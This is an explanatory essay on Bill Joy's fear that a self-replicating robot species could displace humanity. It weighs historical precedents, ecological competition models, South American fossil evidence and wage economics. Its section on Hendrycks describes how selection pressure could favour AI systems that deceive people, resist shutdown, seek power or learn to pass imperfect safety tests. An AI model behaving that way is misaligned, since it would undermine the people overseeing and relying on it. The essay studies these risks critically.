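# Would a superior robot species threaten humanity, and could technological progress remove the threat?

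## What did Bill Joy fear, and where did the idea of a robot species come from?

The fear that intelligent machines might displace humanity, as stronger species have displaced weaker ones, is almost as old as the theory of evolution. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces it to a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, four years after Darwin published *The Origin of Species*. The version most people now know comes from *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in the technology magazine *Wired*. In it, the American computer scientist Bill Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species.

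A robot species is a population of intelligent machines that can maintain, copy and change itself without human help. Joy uses a looser definition, an intelligent robot that can make "evolved copies of itself". The stricter definition excludes robots that can assemble others but still depend on people to mine their metals, make their chips and run their power stations. Displacement means that humans lose their resources, control or existence to machines, whether or not the machines intend it. Some displacement could be reversed, since people might later win back lost land or influence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

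### How Joy came to the question

Joy was an unlikely person to raise the alarm. He wrote much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student, helped found the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and was its chief scientist when the essay appeared. Markoff (2000), who reported on the essay for the *New York Times*, noted that such warnings had previously come mostly from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

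By his own account, Joy's unease began in a hotel bar at a telecommunications conference in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined them and continued a discussion he and Searle had begun on a panel. Kurzweil argued that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and he was shaken to hear a near-term forecast from a man whose record as an inventor he respected. He does not address Searle's objection, and he hardly needed to, since a machine that feels nothing could still take land, energy or power away from people.

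Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted near immortality for humans who merged with robotic technology. Joy thought it understated the dangers. It also quoted a passage on human dependence on machines, and Joy learned on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Around the same time Joy read *Robot*, by Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compared the arrival of superior robots to that of North American mammals among the marsupials of South America, and he expected robots eventually to succeed humanity. Joy then flew to Los Angeles to discuss these ideas with a friend, the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

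Joy took most of the forecasts in his essay from other people. He accepted Kurzweil's timetable and Moravec's biological argument almost entirely, but he thought both men were too calm about what they predicted.

### The argument, premise by premise

Joy's essay is closer to a memoir than a proof, so the reader has to piece together the argument from his anecdotes. The argument is roughly as follows.

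1. By about 2030, computers will be powerful enough for intelligent robots.
2. From an intelligent robot to a robot species is only "a small step".
3. Robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines can all replicate themselves, as earlier weapons could not, so one accident or one crime can grow.
4. Commercial competition drives all three technologies forward, and nobody has a brake.
5. Human extinction is a possible result.

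He concluded that people should deliberately refrain from developing the most dangerous technologies, a remedy that he called relinquishment.

The date of 2030 comes from Moore's law, the observation that chips improve at a steady exponential rate. Until 1999 Joy had expected physical limits to stop this improvement around 2010. That summer the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy then extended the trend to 2030 and arrived at machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A millionfold increase over thirty years is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months.

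Predicting machine intelligence from computer speed requires an estimate of how much computing would match a brain, and the estimates depended heavily on method. In an April 2000 talk at Stanford University, reproduced in organism.earth's *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, Moravec put a machine running a billion instructions a second on a level with a guppy. He based this on how much efficient code it would take to do the job of a few hundred neurons, such as finding edges in an image. Kurzweil preferred to simulate the neurons themselves, which takes far more computing. Moravec expected household robots roughly on a level with lizards by perhaps 2010, and mouse-like ones that learn from reward and punishment about ten years later. He expected these to be followed by machines that rehearse their actions in a simulated world, and then by machines that reason abstractly, all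 within thirty or forty years. Kurzweil gave a firmer date, suggesting at a Carnegie Mellon conference that October that machines would match human intelligence by 2030, as Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reported.

Joy offered no estimate of his own, and his experience gave him little reason to expect intelligent machines. He writes that in decades of designing software and microprocessors, he never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because the software was so fragile and the machines so clearly could not think. He concluded that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. If that is right, engineers who try to build a safe successor to humanity will probably fail to make it safe, but they may equally well fail to build it at all.

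The "small step" to a robot species is the least supported part of Joy's essay. He states it in one sentence, and his closest thing to evidence is a report by the biologist Stuart Kauffman on a peptide, a short chain of 32 amino acids, that can catalyse its own synthesis. Joy takes this as a hint that self-replication may be more widespread than anyone had thought. John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and his colleague Paul Duguid replied within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating all the later steps on a path as trivial once somebody has taken the first, and gave the jump from replicating peptides to a robot species as an example. The Register had already made much the same complaint in March, in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*.

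The complaint seems fair. A peptide needs only a few ingredients in solution, whereas a robot needs refineries and chip factories. Joy may have assumed that a robot with an engineer's mind could work out the missing steps for itself, which is a serious idea, since a peptide has no intelligence. But knowing how to build a chip factory is different from having one, and Joy doesn't explain in the essay how the robots would get one.

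Joy thought self-replication set the new technologies apart. A self-replicating system makes working copies of itself, which can then make more copies. A bomb explodes once, he argued, but "one bot can become many". He had spent much of his career on computer networks and knew how self-copying programs could get out of control. At worst, those programs disabled a machine or brought down a network, but the same process in the physical world could do far greater damage. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who had warned that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells might crowd out real plants, and that tiny replicators might reduce the biosphere to dust. Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem.

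Self-replicating machines are a worry because their numbers could grow exponentially. If a machine and all its copies each made one copy a month, there would be more than a billion machines after thirty months, provided that nothing they needed ran short. In practice something does run short, and whether replication is a catastrophe or a nuisance depends on how soon that happens.

Joy links self-replication to a separate feature, ease of access. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information. He writes that the new technologies will need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so small groups will be able to use them with knowledge alone. That is plausible for an engineered virus, which copies itself and can be made in a small laboratory. It is a poor fit for robots, because a robot industry able to reproduce itself might be among the largest and most conspicuous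 things anyone has ever built.

His point about commerce has held up better. Governments developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for sale, driven by competition and the prospect of enormous rewards. Moravec agreed about the competitive pressure but drew the opposite conclusion. In organism.earth's transcript, he recalls a slogan from American manufacturing in the late 1980s, "automate, emigrate, or evaporate". Because a firm that slightly improves one process grows at the expense of a firm that does not, he put the possibility of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero". Piller, in *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, reported that the social critic Theodore Roszak feared this competition more than he feared terrorists or governments.

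Brown and Duguid rejected the idea that nobody could slow these technologies. In the 1950s futurists promised a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties against proliferation then greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops looked just as unstoppable until about 1999, when consumers began to boycott them and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. These are good counterexamples to the view that commercial momentum always wins. But nuclear plants and modified crops frightened the people who lived near them or ate them, and customers would have much less reason to object to a robot that makes ordinary goods more cheaply.

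Joy's essay cites two estimates of humanity's chances, both made by other people. He reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Both are judgements that were not calculated from past cases, and Leslie's covers many kinds of danger, so it is little guide to the risk from robots in particular. Joy adds that such estimates leave out horrible outcomes short of extinction, which count as existential risks if they are permanent. His argument does not depend on a number, because he claims only that people ought to proceed with great caution if extinction is even possible. Most of his critics attacked the remedy he based on this modest claim.

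### Robots as rivals, technologies as weapons

Joy's essay mixes two different dangers. In the first, intelligent machines compete with people or take over their decisions, which could happen without anyone intending harm. In the second, which Joy called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", someone wants to cause harm and now has the means. His model for this is Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills selectively. Gray goo fits neither case, since it could begin with a laboratory accident and the replicators would have no minds.

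In Reason's *Joy, to the World*, Virginia Postrel observed that Joy opens with robots and then moves quickly to the nearer threat of an engineered plague. She granted that the technologies could be "genuinely scary", but she too set the killer robots aside, in a parenthesis, and wrote mostly about biotechnology and nanotechnology.

The distinction matters because an answer to one danger may not answer the other. In a talk at Stanford, transcribed by organism.earth, Moravec argued that societies develop something like immune systems against terrorists. Knowledge of how to make dynamite has spread everywhere and isolated attacks do happen, but people have found ways to limit them. If somebody released an artificial disease, a thousand times as many people would work to stop it as had created it. He allowed that there would still be "considerable damage", but this is a reasonable case for expecting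 humanity to survive malice. It doesn't address displacement by superior competitors, which his own book illustrates with marsupials. When robot firms outbid people for energy and land, there is no attacker to mobilise against, and many of the people who might have mobilised are the firms' customers. Moravec also suggested that people could escape engineered diseases by becoming non-biological, a defence against misuse that would bring the age of robots closer.

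Postrel's strongest practical objection, published in Reason, was that a worldwide ban would require constant surveillance of every garage and basement on the planet. That is perhaps true for a virus, but nobody could hide a self-sustaining robot economy in a basement, so rival robots ought to be easier to detect than weapons. They may be no easier to stop, because many more people would want them.

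### From Butler to Dyson

Joy borrowed the rivalry from Moravec, but the idea was well over a century old. The narrator of Benjamin Disraeli's 1844 novel *Coningsby* marvels at the machines that make machines in Manchester's factories. Taylor and Dorin argue that once Darwin had published, writers needed only to combine evolution with the idea of machines making machines, and Butler did so almost at once. In his 1863 letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he argued that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. He thought people would be well-treated pets, because machines would still rely on them for food, repairs and reproduction. Then he imagined a time when the machines' own "reproductive organs" had developed further. Butler's picture is reassuring only while machines depend on people, and later versions of the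 argument also turn on whether that dependence lasts.

Butler kept changing his mind. In a second letter, in 1865, he treated machines as extensions of the human body that would improve the people who used them. By the time of his novel *Erewhon*, in 1872, he feared that they were evolving as parasites on their makers. Taylor and Dorin highlight two points in the novel that bear directly on Joy. First, machines can reproduce collectively, with no single machine copying itself, just as a flower depends on bees to reproduce. This answers the objection that no robot could carry a whole factory inside it, and it is the reason for defining a robot species as a population. Second, economic demand can drive the evolution of machines. People spend vast labour on improving machines because they believe better ones serve their interests, so natural selection among machines can begin long before any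 machine has desires of its own. Joy's premise about commercial pressure thus appeared in *Erewhon* 128 years before Joy used it.

Around 1867 the young Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, described to a Cambridge debating club a learning machine made of wheels and bands. It might build others like itself with slight variations, so that natural selection would apply. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot". Its robots do most of the work in the factory that makes robots, but they cannot reproduce without a secret formula that the humans hold, and the climax is a struggle over that document. Taylor and Dorin find that Čapek is the only one of the early authors they review who engages seriously with the idea that people might control how robots reproduce. Most of the others thought the rise of ever more intelligent machines was inevitable.

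The physicist J. D. Bernal was more hopeful. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), he proposed hollow globes some ten miles across, built largely from asteroid material and each home to twenty or thirty thousand people. The globes would repair themselves and build more globes. He also expected people to replace more and more of their bodies with artificial parts, and called the unimproved human "an evolutionary dead end". He would not allow artificial life to evolve freely, except in experiments. Technologists now offer moving into space and merging with machines as escapes from the threat Joy feared, but both ideas predate the electronic computer. Bernal also saw a difficulty with moving into space, which would give competitors more room without ending the competition. Taylor and Dorin recount that he expected the multiplying globes to compete for sunlight and asteroids until some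 had to leave the solar system.

The historian of technology George Dyson took Butler's title for his book, *Darwin Among the Machines*, and Joy learned of the older tradition through Dyson. Dyson wrote that the players in the game of life and evolution are human beings, nature and machines. He was on the side of nature, but he suspected that nature "is on the side of the machines."

Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, because change frightens them. He had a point, and Taylor and Dorin concede that the works they collected may lean towards dystopia. They also note that nobody had yet built the large self-reproducing machines described in those works. But Butler was writing about steam engines, and machines' failure to supplant humanity in the nineteenth century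 is weak evidence about what computers might do in the twenty-first.

### The reception in 2000

Joy's essay caused an immediate sensation in the press, but he was disappointed that few colleagues in his industry rallied to him. On 1 April, he appeared with Kurzweil and Moravec at a Stanford symposium, along with sympathisers and critics of the roboticists. Foresight Institute's *Controversial spiritual robots debate now online* lists the astronomer Frank Drake and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter among the participants. Postrel, in Reason, called Joy's proposals naive and totalitarian. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* that people who predicted a machine takeover had confused ideal computers with real ones, which behave differently. According to Scientific American, Raj Reddy, founder of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, said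 at the university's conference in October that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that exceeded human capabilities.

Some of these replies have aged worse than Joy's essay. Brown and Duguid argued partly from the technology of the time, when robots could not learn in any significant way and computers were nowhere near the linguistic competence of a five-year-old. Computers now converse and write programs, and investors have provided billions of dollars to develop the technology. Brown and Duguid also argued that many hard steps separate a clever machine from a self-sustaining population of machines, and that people can intervene at each step. That argument does not depend on what computers could do in 2000, and it still needs an answer.

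Joy's premises therefore leave two questions open. How could machines come to displace people if nobody intends it? And could further technology prevent that, or would it mostly speed it up?

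## Would superior robots displace people as one species displaces another?

Hans Moravec thought machines could displace people without anyone intending it, and he based this on natural history. In a passage of *Robot* that Joy quotes, he claims that "biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." His example is South America. Ten million years ago, he writes, the isthmus of Panama was under the sea and the continent was full of marsupials (mammals such as opossums and kangaroos, most of which carry their young in a pouch), including pouched versions of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus rose, placental mammals, whose young develop for longer in the womb, came down from the north. Their metabolisms, nervous systems and reproductive systems were only slightly better, but within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials.

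Moravec thought that superior robots would displace people in the same way in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford what they need to live. But he added that real markets are not completely free. Governments collect taxes, and they could use the money to let people live in style on the work of robots, "perhaps for a long while".

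The analogy combines a theory about the effects of competition with a claim about what happened in South America, and the theory is better supported than the historical claim.

### How much competition can the weaker side survive?

According to the ecological theory of competitive exclusion, one population disappears because another uses the same limiting resources more effectively. *No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) describes this as the rule that species with identical niches cannot coexist indefinitely. A niche is roughly the conditions and resources a species depends on. People and robots would not have identical niches, since robots don't eat and people don't run on electricity, but both need land, energy and water. So it matters how much overlap the weaker competitor can survive.

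Ecologists usually approach this with the Lotka-Volterra equations, named after the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. For a population of H humans and R robots, they are:

dH/dt = rH(1 − (H + aR)/K)

dR/dt = sR(1 − (R + bH)/M)

The left-hand side of the first equation is how fast the human population changes. K is the number of people the environment could support if there were no robots, and r is how fast the population grows when it is far below that number. M and s are the same quantities for robots. The term a measures how much one robot uses up the resources humans need. If a is 0.5, two robots use as much of those resources as one extra person would. The term b measures how much one human uses up the resources robots need. The human population stops growing when H + aR reaches K, and shrinks when H + aR is greater than K.

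Suppose the environment can support 10 billion humans or 100 billion robots, and a and b are both 0.5. A full population of 100 billion robots then uses up what 50 billion people need, in a world that can support only 10 billion. The human population keeps shrinking until it reaches zero. People barely reduce the number of robots in the meantime, because even 10 billion humans take up the room of only 5 billion robots.

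If a is 0.05 and everything else stays the same, a hundred robots use up what five people need, which leaves enough for about five people. Setting both growth rates to zero gives H + 0.05R = 10 and R + 0.5H = 100, and the solution is about 5.1 humans and 97.4 robots. People have lost about half of what used to support them, so they have been displaced but have not died out. The robots have ten times the human capacity in both cases, so superiority alone doesn't determine who survives.

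In this example people survive only if a is less than K/M, which is 0.1. The growth rates r and s do not appear in that condition, so robots that copy themselves quickly would bring on the result sooner without changing it. The decline could still be slow. If people multiply by at most 1 per cent a year and the robots have already reached their full number, a human population that is dying out shrinks by 4 or 5 per cent a year and halves about every fifteen years, which would not look like a war to anyone living through it.

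The threshold also falls as M rises, which is probably the model's most useful result. With a at 0.05, people survive when the world supports 100 robots but die out when it supports 200, even though each robot takes no more than before. People could therefore live alongside a robot economy for decades and then die out only because it grew.

But the equations leave out nearly everything people would use to protect themselves. In the model robots take what they need, whereas in an economy somebody owns the land and can refuse to sell it. A government can reserve farmland for food, so that robots can't reduce that part of the supply, however many there are. People can also trade resources for things they want that machines make, in which case a may even be negative. If a is −0.05, the human population settles at about 14.6, up from the original 10. Machines have mostly had this effect so far,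 since tractors and fertiliser plants let the Earth feed far more people than it otherwise could.

An even bigger omission from the model is that people design robots. The values of a, b and M are facts of nature for wild mammals, but people partly choose them for robots by deciding what the machines run on, how many to build and where to put them, perhaps even whether to keep them on Earth. All these protections need somebody with the power to enforce them, and the model cannot show whether people would keep that power.

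### What happened in South America

Moravec's account needs correcting in almost every respect, but he was right that the southern mammals fared much worse. According to *In the Wake of Invasion*, more than half of the mammal genera now living in South America descend from northern immigrants, while only 10 per cent of North American genera have southern ancestry.

Marsupials shared the continent with native hoofed mammals, and with rodents and monkeys whose ancestors had come from Africa. The large predators that Moravec's pouched "tigers" bring to mind were sparassodonts, an extinct group of close marsupial relatives rather than marsupials in the strict sense. The group included fox-like and sabre-toothed forms and ranged from 250 grams to more than 200 kilograms. Sparassodonts are still a good test of his claim, because earlier palaeontologists often blamed their extinction on competition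 from carnivorans, the order that contains cats, dogs, weasels and raccoons.

Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz (2011), in *The Evolution of the Cenozoic Terrestrial Mammalian Predator Guild in South America*, describe what the fossil record should show if one group displaced another by competition. One group should decline as the other grows, and the two should live in the same places, at the same time and in similar ways. No change in climate or vegetation should coincide with the decline. If the second group spreads only after the first has gone, it has taken a place that was already empty. To see which pattern fitted, Prevosti and colleagues counted the species of both groups in each geological age and estimated their size and diet, largely from their teeth.

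The sparassodonts peaked at eleven species in the early Miocene, although an unusually good fossil record may exaggerate the peak. They had seven species in the late Miocene and two shortly before they died out, including the sabre-toothed *Thylacosmilus*. Their numbers began to fall at about the time the first carnivorans appeared, as Moravec's story requires. But there were then at most four species of carnivorans, and the early ones were small omnivores, while nearly all the sparassodonts of the time ate mainly meat. Carnivorans reached about twenty species only in the early Pleistocene, after the sparassodonts had died out.

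Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, studied the same extinction with a statistical method that allows for gaps in the fossil record. They used 352 fossils of 66 species to estimate how often new sparassodont species arose and how often old ones died out. Extinctions began to outpace new species about 17 million years ago. The first carnivorans arrived some ten million years later, and the extinction rate did not rise when they came. Cats, dogs and weasels, which would have been much more serious rivals, reached the continent only after the last sparassodont had died. Tarquini and colleagues also found no link between the extinction and competition from meat-eating opossums or terror birds, which were large ground-dwelling predators.

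They did find links with the loss of prey, with falling temperatures and carbon dioxide, and with the rise of the Andes, which made the continent drier. These are correlations over millions of years, so it is hard to tell what caused what. Tarquini and colleagues acknowledge that the same cooling may have harmed both predators and prey. Prevosti worked on both studies, so they are not wholly independent. The timing is still difficult to explain away, because rivals that had not yet arrived could not have outcompeted the predators.

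Another team, Freitas-Oliveira and colleagues, compared the climates inhabited by the southern sabretooth *Thylacosmilus* and its northern counterpart *Smilodon*, the pair most easily taken for rivals. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), *Thylacosmilus* scored 0.1 with *Smilodon populator* and 0.34 with *Smilodon fatalis*. However, its known range was confined to Argentina, where nobody had found *Smilodon fatalis*. The comparison rested on only 28 fossil records, so it would not persuade many people by itself, but it agrees with the other two studies.

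So the sparassodonts declined over about fourteen million years, not the few thousand Moravec allowed. The land bridge was also less of a turning point than he supposed. It formed around three million years ago, but *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* points to evidence that animals had crossed before then, and that environmental changes helped to trigger the exchange. Ground sloths, for example, had reached North America by about nine million years ago.

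Many southern mammals besides the sparassodonts also disappeared. *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) traced the lopsided outcome of the interchange to these extinctions, which left fewer southern mammals to spread north. In an interview for the journal that published the study, Juan Carrillo told Azar (2020) that the old story of less competitive southern mammals was oversimplified. His plain-language summary, *The puzzling history of South American mammals*, calls the cause of their disappearance an open question. Competition may have played some part. Another possibility is that the northern carnivorans were better hunters and ate many of the southern mammals to extinction, which would be predation rather than the process in Moravec's analogy.

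The same distinction matters for modern invasions. Ecologists know of many cases in which newcomers ate native species to extinction and far fewer in which they merely outcompeted them. Brown tree snakes, for example, reached Guam in the 1940s and ate most of its native forest birds to extinction there. Even the clearest cases of competition often involve other causes. American grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales, partly because they carry a virus that kills the reds. Competition from the dingo contributed to the disappearance of the thylacine and the Tasmanian devil from mainland Australia, but Tarquini and colleagues think growing human activity and climate change mattered more.

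This undermines Moravec's statement that species almost never survive a superior competitor. Many species survive one by living somewhere else or eating something else, and people would at least try to do the equivalent. The equations still describe what would happen if the overlap were large enough.

Moravec's better example, given in brackets, was the effect of humans on countless other species. People drove gorillas towards extinction by hunting them and clearing forests for other purposes, not by competing with them for food. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, observes that gorillas and tigers are far stronger than people but now depend entirely on them for survival. If machines ever had that much power over humans, human survival would depend on the machines' restraint, and their character would matter more than their demand for land.

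### Would selection make machines selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will tend to produce machines without that restraint, even if nobody sets out to build them. He reasons that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development, and that it usually favours selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

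Natural selection does not require genes. Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Differential reproduction: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems meet these conditions easily. Companies and armies adapt them to different jobs. Developers base new versions on old ones, or at least reuse the data and designs that worked. Customers adopt some systems widely and ignore others. As Butler saw, none of this requires a machine that can copy itself.

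Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without malice, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. This definition is very broad. Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly, and the power loom would also meet that standard. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even counts as selfish an AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems, if those systems are harder for humans to interpret. Many AIs that are selfish in this sense would be ordinary, useful products. The worrying claim is the narrower one that selection favours machines that deceive people, resist shutdown and seek power.

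Hendrycks has a plausible mechanism for each of these that doesn't require the AI to have a survival instinct. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its own never to get caught breaking the law, the second system has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies copy it. Similarly, a system so entangled in a firm's daily work that switching it off would be a disaster is more likely to still be running after a few rounds of cost-cutting than one that is easy to switch off.

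How far this goes depends on more than the three conditions. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general description of how traits change over generations, to show that selection is not confined to biology. The same equation shows where his argument could fail. Let z be some trait, such as a readiness to deceive, and let w be the number of copies that a design leaves. The change in the average of z from one generation to the next is:

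Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first term measures selection and is positive if the more deceptive designs leave more copies. Cov is the covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise together, and w̄ is the average number of copies. The second term covers changes between a design and its own successors, and E means an average over all the designs. In wild animals these changes are often close to random and tend to cancel out, but in AI they include everything developers do to make the next version behave better, so the second term could outweigh the first.

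Even the first term can be positive or negative. Suppose a design that cuts corners has 1 per cent of the market and spreads 10 per cent faster than competing designs in each round. It will have about half the market after 48 rounds. But if inspections and lawsuits make it spread 10 per cent more slowly than the others, its share will shrink at about the same pace. Evolution will happen in both cases, and people have some influence over its direction.

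Hendrycks considers whether machines might evolve to cooperate with people, since cooperation is common in nature. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group with regurgitated blood, and many animals take risks to protect relatives. He doubts that the causes of such behaviour would lead machines to cooperate with people. Animals return favours when they expect something back, and people may one day have little to offer a much more capable machine. Machines that favoured their kin would favour other machines. Competition between groups rewards loyalty within a group and often viciousness towards outsiders, and humans could easily be the outsiders.

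All of that seems right about wild animals. But sheepdogs obey shepherds, who aren't their kin, because people spent thousands of years breeding the most helpful dogs. Developers similarly choose which systems to release, copy and build on. Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, the web browser, fits breeding better than the liver fluke. Internet Explorer died out, despite Microsoft's efforts to protect it, because users found it slow and insecure, and browsers that served them better replaced it.

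Moravec (1993) had also expected something like breeding. *The Age of Robots* described robots that would learn from programs rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest. Some versions would make robots behave unexpectedly and might endanger the people testing them. He therefore proposed that manufacturers screen the programs in simulation before putting them into real machines, a check that the placental mammals entering South America had not gone through.

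Hendrycks's best answer to the comparison, though, is that breeders only get what they can recognise. A product can spread because it is useful or merely because it appears useful. Developers train AI systems by rewarding answers that people think are true. When a system knows more than the people judging it, a false answer that suits their beliefs may earn more reward than a true one. Similarly, rice farmers who weeded by hand pulled up the barnyard grass they could spot, and over many generations the grass came to look like rice. Joy makes a related point about antibiotics and DDT, which killed the vulnerable bacteria and mosquitoes and left resistant ones to multiply. An imperfect safety test could likewise favour machines that are good at passing it.

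Developers also compete with one another. Hendrycks expects that if some build considerate machines, others will build less considerate ones and take their customers. He notes that developers have already given up some control for performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero taught itself chess and other games. It was stronger and far more versatile, but much harder to understand. This is good evidence that competition can make machines more opaque, but not that it makes them selfish, since AlphaZero's only objective is to win board games. Hendrycks also concedes that unprecedented global coordination could reduce the competition and so weaken the selection, although he does not expect it by default.

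His case rests on analogies, on trends like this one and on a scenario that he labels fictional. The *Overview* adds little independent support because it draws heavily on his paper. A real test would track AI systems over many releases to see whether the ones people copied most were more deceptive, or harder to switch off, than the ones people dropped. Hendrycks does not report such a test. Without one, his argument gives a reason to expect pressure towards selfish machines but does not show how strong that pressure is compared with developers' efforts to resist it.

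The comparison with breeding also applies only while people choose which machines to copy. Hendrycks expects AI systems to take over designing their successors, perhaps with many generations passing in minutes, and people could not examine each one. A robot species that designed its own successors would therefore not be bred by people.

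## Could people be priced out of existence by robot industry?

Moravec's prediction could come true even if machines are not selfish or hostile. In the passage Joy quotes, competing robot firms price people out only "incidentally".

Suppose a hectare of farmland earns 500 dollars a year when planted with wheat, and a robot firm could earn 5,000 dollars by covering it with solar panels. The firm can outbid the farmer, and competing firms will bid the rent up to nearly what the land is worth to them. Farmers will then keep growing wheat only if its price covers the higher rent, so bread becomes more expensive even though nobody has attacked anyone.

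Seven years before Joy's essay, Moravec worried about nearly the opposite in *The Age of Robots*. He expected robots to make food and manufactured goods so efficiently that prices would plummet. But by then most people would live by selling services to one another, and as the last workers left industry, money would stop flowing from it back to everyone else. In what he called "the ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

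That extreme could not last, because a firm has no reason to keep making bread it cannot sell. But firms don't have to sell to people. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) points out that they could go on buying from one another in order to grow. An economy could therefore boom with hardly any human customers. People's survival would depend on whether their incomes covered the cost of staying alive.

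### Why trade does not guarantee a living wage

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in the early nineteenth century. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output to do it than someone else would. Even a worker who is worse than someone else at every task can therefore have a comparative advantage in one of them.

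Suppose a robot can tend 20 gardens or process 40 invoices in a day, while a person can tend 5 gardens or process 5 invoices. To tend one garden, the robot gives up processing two invoices, while the person gives up only one. If the person tends 5 gardens, a robot has a quarter of a day free to process 10 more invoices, twice as many as the person could have done. Total output rises, so there is always some wage at which both sides gain from hiring the person.

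That wage may be very low. If a robot costs 8 dollars a day to hire, the quarter of a robot's day that the person saves is worth 2 dollars, so an employer will pay at most 2 dollars for the gardening. This is double the 1 dollar the person would have earned processing invoices, but if a person needs 5 dollars a day to stay alive, the person still starves.

The economist Noah Smith drew a hopeful conclusion from the same principle in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argued that computing power will stay scarce and that its owners will use it where it is worth most. If a robot could earn 80 dollars a day elsewhere, using it to garden for a quarter of a day costs 20 dollars, so a person can earn up to 20 dollars for the same work. Smith acknowledged that people could still suffer if AI competed with them for energy.

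Matthew Barnett disagrees in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means technology that can replace human workers in every task. He accepts that people would gain from trading with such machines, but the principle doesn't guarantee how large the gain would be. People could always find work if they accepted low enough pay, but that pay might not be enough to live on.

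Barnett's argument seems stronger unless something stops people from building more robots. If a robot earns 80 dollars a day and costs 8 to build and run, investors will keep building them, and each new one will take a less valuable job than the last. Restrepo (2025) explains in *We Won't be Missed* why specialisation doesn't protect people. When one trading partner is far bigger than the other, it produces both goods and sets their relative price. If robots were numerous enough, they would tend gardens as well as process invoices, and people could charge no more for gardening than the robots did.

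### What ownership changes

So far the cost of living has stayed at 5 dollars. Suppose 3 of those dollars pay for the land and energy needed for food and shelter, and robots multiply until land and energy cost twice as much. The cost of living then rises to 8 dollars. Robots need some land and energy too, so suppose the cost of having one do the person's job rises from 2 dollars to 2.50, and the wage rises with it.

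| Daily income | Before rents double | After rents double | Compared with subsistence of $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker who owns nothing | $2 | $2.50 | $5.50 short |
| Worker with land that rents for $3 at first | $5 | $8.50 | $0.50 to spare |
| Worker with shares that pay a steady $3 | $5 | $5.50 | $2.50 short |

The landowner ends up slightly better off, because the rent that ruins the first worker is part of her income. The shareholder survives only if dividends rise from $3 to $5.50. They might rise much further, since robot firms are the ones growing, but those firms must also pay the higher rents. Owning a robot outright would be much like owning shares, since the owner would earn money by hiring it out and pay to run and replace it.

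Being priced out is therefore mainly a danger to people who have only their labour to sell. Barnett expects wages to collapse eventually but is broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, government payments or charity. He does not rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

### What the economic models find

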